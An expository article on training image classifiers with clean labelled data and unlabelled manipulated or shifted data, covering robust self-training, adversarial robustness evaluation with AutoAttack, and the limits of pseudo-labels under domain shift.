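# Learning from partly manipulated data: clean labelled samples, unlabelled manipulated samples, and the risks of fine-tuning on unlabelled shifted inputs

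## Clean and manipulated samples, with and without labels

Most image classifiers learn from labelled samples, which are inputs paired with the correct answer, such as a photograph with the word "cat". Labels are expensive because people have to supply them, and some need an expert, such as a radiologist to mark lesions on a scan. Unlabelled inputs are cheap and plentiful. Semi-supervised learning trains one model on both, usually a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one.

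Some of those inputs may have been manipulated before training starts. A manipulated sample is an input that differs from its natural form, by accident or on purpose. The correct answer usually stays the same. For example, a photograph of a cat with fog added still shows a cat. Manipulations that occur without an adversary, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, are called corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err, and it can be too small for a person to notice. Shifted input is a broader term for any input from a different distribution than the labelled training data. A cartoon cat in a pool meant for photographs is a shifted input even though nobody has altered it.

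### Four kinds of training sample

A sample can be labelled or unlabelled, and either clean or manipulated, which gives four combinations. The examples below use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images.

| | Clean | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled** | A CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, with the label "frog" | The same photograph after the trainer has blurred it, still with the label "frog" |
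| **Unlabelled** | An ordinary photograph from the web, with no label | A photograph from the web to which a stranger added noise before uploading it |

Trainers know which samples have been manipulated if they made the changes themselves, for example by blurring images. A pool from the web comes with no such record, so they have to infer it from the samples or from the model's behaviour on them. Labels don't show whether a sample has been manipulated, and a labelled set from an outside supplier can hide a backdoor (a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input). *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2022) points out that checking every unlabelled sample by hand would require the human labour that semi-supervised learning is meant to save.

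### Who made the manipulation

Much depends on whether the trainer still has the original.

A trainer who makes a noisy copy of an unlabelled photograph can run a model on the clean original and use its answer as the training target for the copy. The noise doesn't change what the photograph shows, so the correct answer is the same for both, and the target is wrong only as often as the model errs on clean photographs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They labelled 500,000 unperturbed images with an ordinary classifier, then searched for adversarial perturbations of those images to train on.

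Now suppose the photograph arrives with the noise already in it. The trainer has no original to run the model on and can only use the model's answer for the noisy input, which is more likely to be wrong. An adversarial perturbation is worse because, if it works on the trainer's model, the answer is wrong by the attacker's design, and training on it reinforces the mistake. The trainer can add more noise and train the model to give the same output for both versions, but the target still comes from an altered input and contains any error that the first alteration caused.

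Results from one situation therefore do not apply to the other. Guo and colleagues note that earlier work on unlabelled data and adversarial robustness assumed that nobody had attacked the unlabelled data.

### The training loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make another number, the loss, small. For semi-supervised learning Guo and colleagues give the general form

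*L* = *L*ₛ + *λL*ᵤ

where *L*ₛ is the supervised loss on the labelled samples, *L*ᵤ is the unsupervised loss on the unlabelled ones, and *λ* is a positive weight. *L*ₛ is normally the cross-entropy, which for one sample is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Methods differ mainly in how they build *L*ᵤ, and there are two common ways to do it.

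One is to use pseudo-labels. A model assigns a label to an unlabelled sample, and training then treats that label as though a person had supplied it. The model that supplies the targets is the teacher. When the teacher is the model itself, or an earlier version of it, the procedure is self-training. Trainers often discard pseudo-labels on which the teacher's confidence falls below a threshold *τ*. For *M* unlabelled samples the loss is then

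*L*ᵤ = (1/*M*) Σ 1[max *q* ≥ *τ*] · (−log *p*(*ŷ*))

where *q* is the teacher's list of class probabilities for a sample, *ŷ* is the class with the highest probability in that list, and *p*(*ŷ*) is the probability that the model in training gives to that class. The bracket equals 1 for a confident pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

The other way is a consistency loss, which penalises the model for giving different answers on two versions of one input. A simple form is the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities. This loss needs no labels, but a model trained on it alone can minimise it by giving the same answer to every input, a failure called prediction collapse. The supervised term *L*ₛ works against this.

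*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined pseudo-labelling with consistency training. The method flips or slightly shifts an unlabelled image, and if the model classifies the result with a confidence of at least 0.95, that class becomes the target for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. For example, if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the lightly altered version, "cat" is the target for the distorted one. If the probability is only 0.80, the image adds nothing to the loss in that step. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy, against 50.2% for pseudo-labels alone and 45.7% for an early consistency method. The consistency method used only mild alterations, so the combination does not explain the whole gap. In FixMatch, the trainer applies all the distortions and always has the undistorted image.

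### Layers, fine-tuning and freezing

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which uses its own parameters to turn one list of numbers into another. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. The trainer may update every parameter or freeze some, which means holding them fixed during fine-tuning.

Normalisation layers need a closer look, because they contain numbers of two kinds. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a widely used version. For each internal value *x* the layer computes

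*y* = *γ*(*x* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + *c*) + *β*

where *μ* and *σ*² are a measured mean and variance, *γ* and *β* are a learned scale and offset, and *c* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch of samples, so the output for one photograph depends on which others happen to share its batch. After training, the layer uses fixed averages from the training data. A model that learned from clear photographs will go on rescaling foggy ones with the statistics of clear ones.

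### Measuring accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmanipulated test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on manipulated ones. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the kind and strength of the manipulation.

For adversarial perturbations, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set. On CIFAR-10, the usual set allows each colour value to change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the standard scale from 0 to 255, which should be too small to change the correct label. Checking every such perturbation is infeasible for networks of practical size, so testers run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that causes a misclassification. A failed search does not prove that no such perturbation exists, so the measured figure is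 an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and showed how much earlier evaluations had overstated robustness. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the model as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. Two follow the gradient, the direction of pixel change that raises the attack's objective fastest. Another looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the last tries random changes without using the model's internals. On 49 defended models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell from 62.5% to 59.5% for the model from Carmon and colleagues,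 and from 66.9% to 26.9% for another model.

AutoAttack remains a standard test of robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, though Bunzel argues that clean accuracy means little without an ordinarily trained model for comparison.

Corruptions call for a different test, because no opponent is looking for the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10. A model's score is an average over corruptions and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions. They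 cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not help with other blurs, so a model trained on the test corruptions could score well and still fail on new ones.

A model can have high clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues also trained a model on their 500,000 pseudo-labelled images without adversarial perturbations. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was zero. The model trained with perturbations had a clean accuracy of 89.7%.

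### When semi-supervised learning counts as robust

In semi-supervised learning, the word "robust" has another meaning. Guo and colleagues call a method robust if its performance does not fall much when the unlabelled training data is contaminated. Performance can be any measure but is usually clean accuracy in practice, so a method can be robust in this sense and have no resistance to adversarial perturbations at test time. Guo and colleagues count adversarial noise, cartoons among photographs, images of irrelevant classes and skewed class proportions as contamination, but only the noise produces manipulated samples in the strict sense.

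The definition has two parts. The change in performance between a clean pool and a contaminated pool must be at most some small number *ε*:

|*P*(contaminated pool) − *P*(clean pool)| ≤ *ε*

And *ε* must be smaller than what the clean pool contributed in the first place:

*ε* < |*P*(clean pool) − *P*(labels only)|

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% with labelled data only and 90% with clean unlabelled data added, a gain of 10 points. If contamination lowers accuracy to 84%, the loss is 6 points and the method can still count as robust. If accuracy falls to 78%, the loss is 12 points, and the trainer would have done better to discard the unlabelled data.

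Whether a contaminated unlabelled pool still helps depends on the method. In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels and added images of classes absent from the labelled set to the unlabelled pool. Training on the labels alone gave 61.7% accuracy. MixMatch scored 73.1% with a clean pool and 67.6% at the highest contamination, so it lost 5.5 points of its 11.4-point gain but still beat labels alone. FreeMatch scored 76.0% with a clean pool but fell to 44.0% at the highest contamination, 17.7 points below labels alone.

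The same experiment exposes a weakness in the formula. With a clean pool, FixMatch scored 61.2%, about half a point worse than training on the labels alone. Because the formula takes absolute values, it counts that loss as a gain and would allow a further loss of almost half a point. Words express the intended minimum better. In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) ask that the method do no worse than training on the labels alone, even in the worst case.

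*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) had already reported that adding unlabelled images from mismatched classes can make a model perform worse than using no unlabelled images at all. He et al. object to tests that fix the size of the unlabelled pool, because each irrelevant image then replaces a useful one, and either change could explain the drop in performance. In their own tests, they keep the number of useful images constant. Some methods still scored below the labels-only model, so losing useful images cannot fully explain the drop.

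Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, used the same control with 40 labels. They kept 50,000 relevant images in the pool and added 50,000 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. FixMatch's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 62.5%, and that of FlexMatch, a variant whose confidence thresholds adapt to each class, fell from 79.2% to 64.3%. They give no labels-only score, so we cannot tell from these figures whether either method meets the condition. When the added images were photographs of house numbers, FixMatch lost less than a point, well within the spread between runs, but its predictions on the pool were concentrated in fewer classes. Their index of concentration, where zero means an even spread, rose from 0.14 to 0.55. Chen and colleagues interpret this as damage that cannot be seen in clean accuracy. They may be right, but half the pool was house numbers, which belong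 to none of the ten classes, and part of the rise may only reflect how the model classified them.

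## Labelling clean inputs first and perturbing them afterwards

In 2019 several research groups independently found that unlabelled images can make a classifier more resistant to adversarial perturbations. The best-known method, Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training (described above), labels the images before perturbing them.

### Robust self-training

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled inputs. This is the teacher.
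2. Run the teacher once over the clean unlabelled inputs and store its answers as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a second model on both sets of inputs with a robust loss.

The teacher does not have to be robust, because it labels only clean inputs. It can therefore be trained in the ordinary way, which gives higher clean accuracy than robust training. The CIFAR-10 teacher classified 96.0% of test images correctly, while the robust models of the time reached 85% to 87%. Unlike FixMatch, the method keeps every pseudo-label, regardless of confidence.

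The second model minimises

Σ *L*ᵣ(*x*, *y*) + *w* Σ *L*ᵣ(*x̃*, *ỹ*)

where the left sum runs over labelled inputs *x* with labels *y*, the right sum runs over unlabelled inputs *x̃* with pseudo-labels *ỹ*, and *w* sets the weight of the unlabelled data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments *w* was in effect 0.1. The robust loss for one input is

*L*ᵣ(*x*, *y*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + *β* · max *D*(*p*(· | *x*) ‖ *p*(· | *x*′))

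The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean input. In the second term, *x*′ is a perturbed copy of *x*, and the maximum is over all copies that the perturbation limit allows. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ), which measures how far the class probabilities *q* are from *p* and is zero when they are equal. This loss comes from TRADES, a method for robust training with labels from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Carmon and colleagues kept its setting of *β* = 6.

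Suppose there are two classes and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean photograph. If the worst perturbed copy lowers this to 0.6, the divergence is 0.23 and adds 1.4 to the loss. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the divergence is 1.76 and adds 10.5. The model can reduce this penalty only by giving similar answers throughout the permitted region.

Finding the worst copy exactly is infeasible, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient ascent. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit of 8/255 is about 0.031. The search starts very close to the clean image and computes how the divergence would change with each colour value. It moves every value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the divergence, then pulls back any value that is more than 0.031 from the original. The result after ten such steps is *x*′. The trainer then updates the model's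 parameters to lower the loss. The next time the same image comes up, the search starts again, because a perturbation that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones. These repeated searches make training slow, and the main CIFAR-10 model took 28 hours on four graphics processors.

The teacher labels the images before they are perturbed, and the divergence uses the prediction on the clean original as its reference. The search can therefore make the perturbation as damaging as possible without corrupting any labels.

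### The Gaussian model

Two results partly explain why unlabelled images help here. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a model needs more samples to become robust than to become accurate, and they proved this for a simple artificial problem. Carmon and colleagues used the same problem to show that the additional samples do not need labels.

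The two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, are equally likely. An input is a list of *d* numbers, *x* = *yμ* + Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ*. If *μ* is a list of ones, for example, each number in the input averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Because *σ* is much larger than 1, a single number carries almost no information about the class, but all *d* of them together nearly determine it.

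The learner multiplies each labelled input by its label and takes the average:

*θ* = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢxᵢ*

Multiplying each input by its label gives *μ* plus noise, and averaging these products reduces the noise. The learner then classifies a new input by the sign of *θ·x*. Its accuracy depends on the margin *m* = *μ·θ*/(*σ*‖*θ*‖), which measures how well *θ* lines up with *μ*. The clean error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *m*, so a margin of 1 gives an error of 16% and a margin of 3 gives about 0.1%.

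An attacker who can change every number by *ε* will push each one towards the wrong class. Each change is tiny compared with the noise, but together they can reduce the margin by up to *ε*√*d*/*σ*. Robust accuracy needs a margin larger than this reduction, while a modest margin is enough for good clean accuracy.

Carmon and colleagues set *σ* = (*n*₀*d*)^¼, which makes *n*₀ labelled samples just enough for modest clean accuracy. The margin after *n* labelled samples is then roughly

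*m* ≈ 1/√(√(*n*₀/*d*) + *n*₀/*n*)

With *n*₀ = 10, *d* = 100,000 and *ε* = 0.4, *σ* is about 32. With ten labelled samples, the margin is about 1 and the clean error is 16%. The attacker can reduce that margin by up to 4, which makes the classifier fail on nearly every input. With 1,000 labelled samples, a hundred times as many, the margin is about 7. At least 3 remains after the attack, so the robust error is about 0.1%.

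Robustness generally requires on the order of *n*₀ · *ε*²√(*d*/*n*₀) samples. Carmon and colleagues prove that four times this number brings the robust error down to 0.1% or less when *d* is large enough. The lower bound from Schmidt and colleagues shows that no learning method can do noticeably better than guessing with fewer than *n*₀ · *ε*²√(*d*/*n*₀) / (8 log *d*) samples.

Now suppose the learner has only the *n*₀ labelled samples and a large unlabelled pool. It trains a teacher on the labels, gives every unlabelled input a pseudo-label, and averages as before. Let *e* be the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong. An input with a correct pseudo-label contributes +*μ* to the average, and one with a wrong pseudo-label contributes −*μ*. The signal that remains is

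(1 − *e*)*μ* − *eμ* = (1 − 2*e*)*μ*

Wrong pseudo-labels shrink the signal but don't change its direction. If *e* = 1/3, six out of nine inputs add *μ* and three subtract it, which leaves a third of the signal. The random noise averages out as the pool grows, except in one of the *d* directions, where some remains because the teacher's answer depends partly on the noise in the input. With enough inputs, even a third of the signal stands out clearly. At *e* = 1/2 there is no signal left, so more data doesn't help.

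Since the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many inputs to reach the same margin, or nine times as many when *e* = 1/3. In the example above, the teacher with ten labels is wrong 16% of the time, so about 2,200 unlabelled inputs could replace the 1,000 labelled ones.

The bound in the proof is more conservative. Carmon and colleagues first show that the teacher's error is very likely at most 1/3, then allow for random variation in the pool, and conclude that at least 1/6 of the signal remains with high probability. They still require *n*₀ labels, but the number of unlabelled inputs rises to 288 · *n*₀ · *ε*²√(*d*/*n*₀), 72 times the number in their bound for labelled data.

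They also consider a pool in which only a share *α* of the inputs belongs to either class and the rest is noise. This multiplies the signal by a further factor of *α*, so the pool has to be 1/*α*² times as large. If half the pool is noise, the learner needs four times as many inputs in total.

In the Gaussian model, a sufficiently accurate classifier is automatically robust, which is not true of image classifiers. The argument also assumes that the teacher's mistakes cancel out, but systematic mistakes on shifted inputs do not.

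### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. They measured robust accuracy with gradient-based attacks at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |
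| Divergence penalty on unlabelled images, without pseudo-labels | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0% |

Robust self-training improved on TRADES by 7.1 points in robust accuracy and 4.8 points in clean accuracy. The unlabelled images seem to be responsible. When Carmon and colleagues trained their own network without them, using the TRADES settings and stopping at the best point, it reached 54.1% robust accuracy. Without the added images, robust accuracy fell towards the end of training while clean accuracy kept rising, a sign of overfitting that did not appear when the images were included.

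Pseudo-labels also mattered. The divergence penalty needs no labels, so a trainer could apply it to the unlabelled images without a teacher, but this gave only 56.5%. Carmon and colleagues suggest that accurate pseudo-labels provide a more direct signal, and that a robust model in training is never accurate enough to teach itself well. They also tried adding entropy minimisation, which trains the model to be more confident in its predictions. On a smaller network, a strong version of it cut clean accuracy from 81.5% to 19.1% and robust accuracy from 53.6% to 15.4%.

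Most of the 80 million unlabelled pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a separate classifier to find those that did and took the 50,000 most confident matches for each class. To see how much this selection mattered, they replaced some of the selected images with random ones from the same collection. With 80% relevant images, performance was close to that of the full selection. With 50%, robustness still improved noticeably. With none, the gain was negligible, though the model did no worse than one trained on labelled data alone. This is a better result than FreeMatch's with irrelevant images, but the setting was much easier, with 50,000 labels instead of 100.

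Robust self-training still beat the fully labelled baseline when only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images were labelled and the rest of the training set was moved to the unlabelled pool. However, the classifier that selected the 500,000 images had used all 50,000 labels, so the experiment somewhat understates how many labels the whole process needs.

SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, allows a cleaner test of what labels contribute. It has a core training set of 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones, all labelled. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra set and compared training on pseudo-labels with training on the true ones. At a perturbation size of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the core set alone, 86.0% with the extra images and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the extra images and true labels. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the images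 themselves. But the teacher had labelled 98.4% of the extra images correctly, so the comparison shows little about how well pseudo-labels from a poor teacher would work.

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so Carmon and colleagues also trained a model whose robustness can be guaranteed. During training, they added random noise to the images instead of searching for perturbations. At test time, the model classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, one can prove, up to a small statistical error, that no perturbation below a certain size can change it. For perturbations of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, adding the unlabelled data raised the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer from 58.6% to 63.8%. It also raised clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

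### Other methods from 2019

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a more general reason why labels are not essential. If a model is wrong on a perturbed input, then either it was already wrong on the clean input or the perturbation changed its answer. So

robust error ≤ clean error + probability that some permitted perturbation changes the answer

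Measuring the clean error requires labels, but a trainer can check whether a perturbation changes the classifier's answer without them, and so can use unlabelled inputs to make such changes less frequent. The inequality holds for any classifier and any kind of perturbation.

For the Gaussian problem, instead of self-training, they find the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is approximately the line through the two class centres. They then need one labelled sample to determine which end of the line belongs to which class, because the unlabelled inputs don't contain that information. Their proof requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to *d*, while the proofs for self-training require only a number proportional to √*d*.

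*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) describes the method closest to robust self-training. It compares two types of target, both computed from the clean image. Fixed targets are pseudo-labels from a teacher trained beforehand, as in robust self-training, except that the cross-entropy applies directly to the perturbed copy. Online targets are the current model's predictions, which change during training.

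They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated up to 32,000 others as unlabelled. With all 32,000, fixed targets worked clearly better than online ones, and combining the two worked best, reaching 54.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 against a 20-step gradient attack. The 4,000 labelled images alone gave 32.5%, and true labels for all the images gave 55.5%, so adding the unlabelled images gave about 94% of the gain from adding the same images with labels. Adding pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images to the full training set raised robust accuracy from 52.6% to 56.3% against a stronger attack.

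Carmon and colleagues compared the two sets of results and found that robust accuracy on a shared attack differed by no more than about a point, while their own clean accuracy was about three points higher. The groups had used different networks, batch sizes and ways of selecting images, so the comparison cannot show which loss is better.

### How accurate the pseudo-labels need to be

Uesato, Carmon and their colleagues concluded that pseudo-labels need not be perfect, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) argued in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* that pseudo-label quality limited the approach. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, their version of the one-off teacher labelled only about 73% of the remaining images correctly. They replaced it with two networks that learn to agree on the unlabelled images. Left alone, the networks gradually become copies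 of each other and repeat the same mistakes, so each also trains on adversarial perturbations made against the other to keep them different. This raised pseudo-label accuracy to between 80% and 90% and improved both the clean and robust accuracy of the final model.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The teachers in the main experiments of Carmon and colleagues were right at least 96% of the time on test images, which left little to gain from better labels. The Gaussian formula assumes only two classes, but as a rough guide, it implies that an error rate of 2% raises the number of inputs needed by 9%, while an error rate of 27% multiplies it by almost five. It is harder to explain why Uesato and colleagues came so close to the result for true labels with only 4,000 labels. Their best method also used online targets, which may have made it less dependent on the teacher. Zhang and colleagues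 worked with smaller networks.

### Generated images

The supply of relevant collected images is limited. Carmon and colleagues doubted that 80 Million Tiny Images held many more than 500,000 images relevant to CIFAR-10, and found that the first 100,000 already provided about half the gain. Later work turned to generated images, mostly from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images a little at a time and can then produce new images by starting from pure noise. A teacher labels each generated image as it would a clean original, and the trainer then perturbs it.

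*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) was an early example. It used 100 million generated images and a much larger network to reach around 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*. They report that the leading method on the RobustBench leaderboard used several hundred million. Robust accuracy has risen from 62.5% in 2019 to 75.3% in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, though larger networks account for some of the progress.

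More data will probably not close the remaining gap entirely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of the network and of the generated dataset but levelled off near 90%. This is partly because some perturbed images also fool people, so the original label is no longer clearly correct. Poor-quality generated images also limit what a larger dataset can achieve.

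### Selecting inputs near the decision boundary

Training on millions of images takes a lot of compute, and many of the images may add little. Ghosh and colleagues propose keeping mainly those near the teacher's decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to another. A small perturbation is more likely to change the prediction for these images than for one that is clearly a frog.

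An obvious way to find such images is to pick those on which the teacher is least confident. Ghosh and colleagues tried this, but neural networks are often overconfident, and the method tended to pick scattered outliers. Their best method uses the teacher's internal representation of each image, a list of numbers from the layer just before the output:

1. Compute this representation for every unlabelled image.
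2. Group the representations with *k*-means, an algorithm that places *k* centres so as to make the squared distances from the points to their nearest centres small.
3. For each image, subtract the distance to the nearest centre from the distance to the second nearest.
4. Rank the images by this difference, smallest first.

An image at distances of 4.0 and 4.1 from its two nearest centres is probably near a boundary because the difference is only 0.1, while one at distances of 2.0 and 6.0, a difference of 4.0, probably lies well inside a class. Training on only borderline images leads to overfitting, so the method fills part of the quota at random. When Ghosh and colleagues selected 200,000 out of a million generated CIFAR-10 images, the best mix was 80,000 from the top of the ranking and 120,000 random ones.

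The results below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack, at perturbation sizes of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.015 for SVHN.

| Unlabelled data | None | Random subset | Selected subset | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% of 500,000 collected images | 49.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% of 1 million generated images | 49.2% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| SVHN, 10% of 531,000 collected images | 68.3% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

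On SVHN, using a tenth of the data worked practically as well as using all of it. On CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the data lowered accuracy by about one point. With collected images, for example, clean accuracy was 88.7% for the selected subset and 89.7% for the full set. Training time fell from 28.5 hours to 14.8 with collected images and from 57.1 to 15.3 with generated ones.

Much of the time saved, however, comes from training for fewer rounds. Models trained on the selected images reached their best robust accuracy after 100 rounds, and Ghosh and colleagues compared them with models trained on all the data for 200 or 400 rounds of the same length. When they stopped training on all the collected images after 100 rounds, robust accuracy was 57.6%, only 0.2 points below the selected subset. For generated images, the gap was 1.3 points. A different schedule for the size of the training steps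 also raised the full-data results to 59.8% and 59.9%, about two points or more above the selected subsets. Selection does clearly reduce the amount of data a trainer has to store.

Images near the boundary are also the ones a teacher is most likely to mislabel. On SVHN, such errors did no measurable harm. With a tenth of the extra data, robust accuracy against a gradient attack was 86.3% with either pseudo-labels or true labels. The teacher was very accurate on SVHN, so the risk may be greater on other datasets.

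Selecting from generated images requires generating all of them first, including those that will be discarded. Ghosh and colleagues therefore adjusted the diffusion model to produce more borderline images by adding the difference between the two distances to its training loss. With 200,000 images made this way, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.4%. The whole process took 15.7 hours, compared with 19.1 hours for generating a million images and selecting from them, and 61.0 hours for training on the full million. Too much adjustment made the images hard to recognise and lowered the final accuracy.

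They also tested selection on chest X-rays, with 852 labelled images from one collection and unlabelled images from another. Robust accuracy was 56% with a selected tenth of the unlabelled images, 53% with a random tenth and 58% with all of them. These figures are weak evidence because the labelled collection is evenly split between two classes, so guessing would score 50%. The test set also has only about 170 images, so the advantage over random selection is about five X-rays.

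## Training on unlabelled inputs that arrive already shifted

Robust self-training works because the teacher labels clean inputs from the distribution it was trained on. Many trainers instead have unlabelled inputs that have already shifted, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no labels. The slides reflect the way that hospital stains and scans tissue, so there is no unshifted version for the teacher to label. Researchers call the labelled distribution the source domain and the unlabelled one the target domain.

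Self-training is still the simplest method. The teacher is now trained on source data and produces pseudo-labels for the target data. Whether this helps depends largely on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

### How pseudo-labels go wrong

*Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Wang and Long, 2021) examined pseudo-labels on VisDA-2017, a benchmark that pairs computer-generated images with photographs. When source and target had the same distribution, each class made up almost the same share of the pseudo-labels as of the true labels. Under shift, the teacher model misclassified most images of several classes, and four of the twelve classes became rare among the pseudo-labels.

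A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a teacher trained on photographs labels 300 sketches, 100 each of cats, dogs and horses:

| | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cats | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 dogs | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 100 horses | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 180 | 20 |

Two thirds of the labels are right. A student that can distinguish the three animals, but can't make finer distinctions, will learn the most common label for each. It learns to label horses as dogs, so its accuracy is also 67%. With 300,000 sketches the proportions stay the same, and the extra data only makes the student more confident in labelling horses as dogs.

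Suppose instead that the teacher makes just as many mistakes but spreads them evenly. Of 100 horses, it labels 67 "horse", 17 "dog" and 16 "cat". "Horse" is now the most common label for horses, and with enough sketches the student gets all three animals right. The Gaussian model above assumes that mistakes cancel out in this way.

The difference between the true class shares and the pseudo-label shares sets a lower limit on the pseudo-label error rate. In the first case there are 80 more "dog" labels than dogs, so at least 80 of the 300 labels, or 27%, must be wrong. In general, the lower limit is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. On VisDA, Liu and colleagues found a distance of 0.26, which hardly changed during training even though the error rate kept falling. Pseudo-label accuracy therefore could not exceed 74%.

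Discarding low-confidence pseudo-labels helps less under shift because confidence is a worse guide to which labels are correct. A correct pseudo-label had higher confidence than a wrong one 89% of the time without shift and 78% of the time with it. If the teacher labels the horses as dogs with high confidence, a confidence threshold keeps those labels and may remove the 20 correct ones.

Liu and colleagues propose checking the pseudo-labels against the labelled source data. Their method trains a temporary classifier on the pseudo-labels alone, then adjusts the layers shared with the main model so that the temporary classifier also works on the source data. If the pseudo-labels mark horses as dogs, the classifier does badly on the labelled horses, and training can correct for that. The method beat earlier ones on 21 of 25 tasks in object recognition and sentiment classification.

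### Following a gradual shift

If the shift happened slowly and the trainer has unlabelled inputs from throughout it, self-training can adapt the model in stages. The current model labels the next batch of inputs, and a new model trains on those labels and then labels the batch after that.

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) tested self-training on Portraits, a collection of school photographs labelled by gender. A model trained on 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935 reached 98% accuracy on other photographs from those years but only 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised the 75% to 77%, while self-training on the 14,000 unlabelled photographs in between, in order of date, raised it to 84%.

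They also prove a bound for linear classifiers. Suppose that no input moves further than *ρ* from one stage to the next, and that the classifier aims to keep inputs at least 1/*R* away from its decision boundary. If *ρ* is smaller than this margin, most inputs stay on the correct side of the old boundary and get the right pseudo-label. Then, with high probability,

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − *ρR*) · old loss + *α*\* + a term proportional to 1/√*n*

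where *α*\* is the lowest loss that any permitted classifier could reach on the new inputs and *n* is the number of unlabelled inputs. The loss here lies between 0 and 1 and is never smaller than the error rate.

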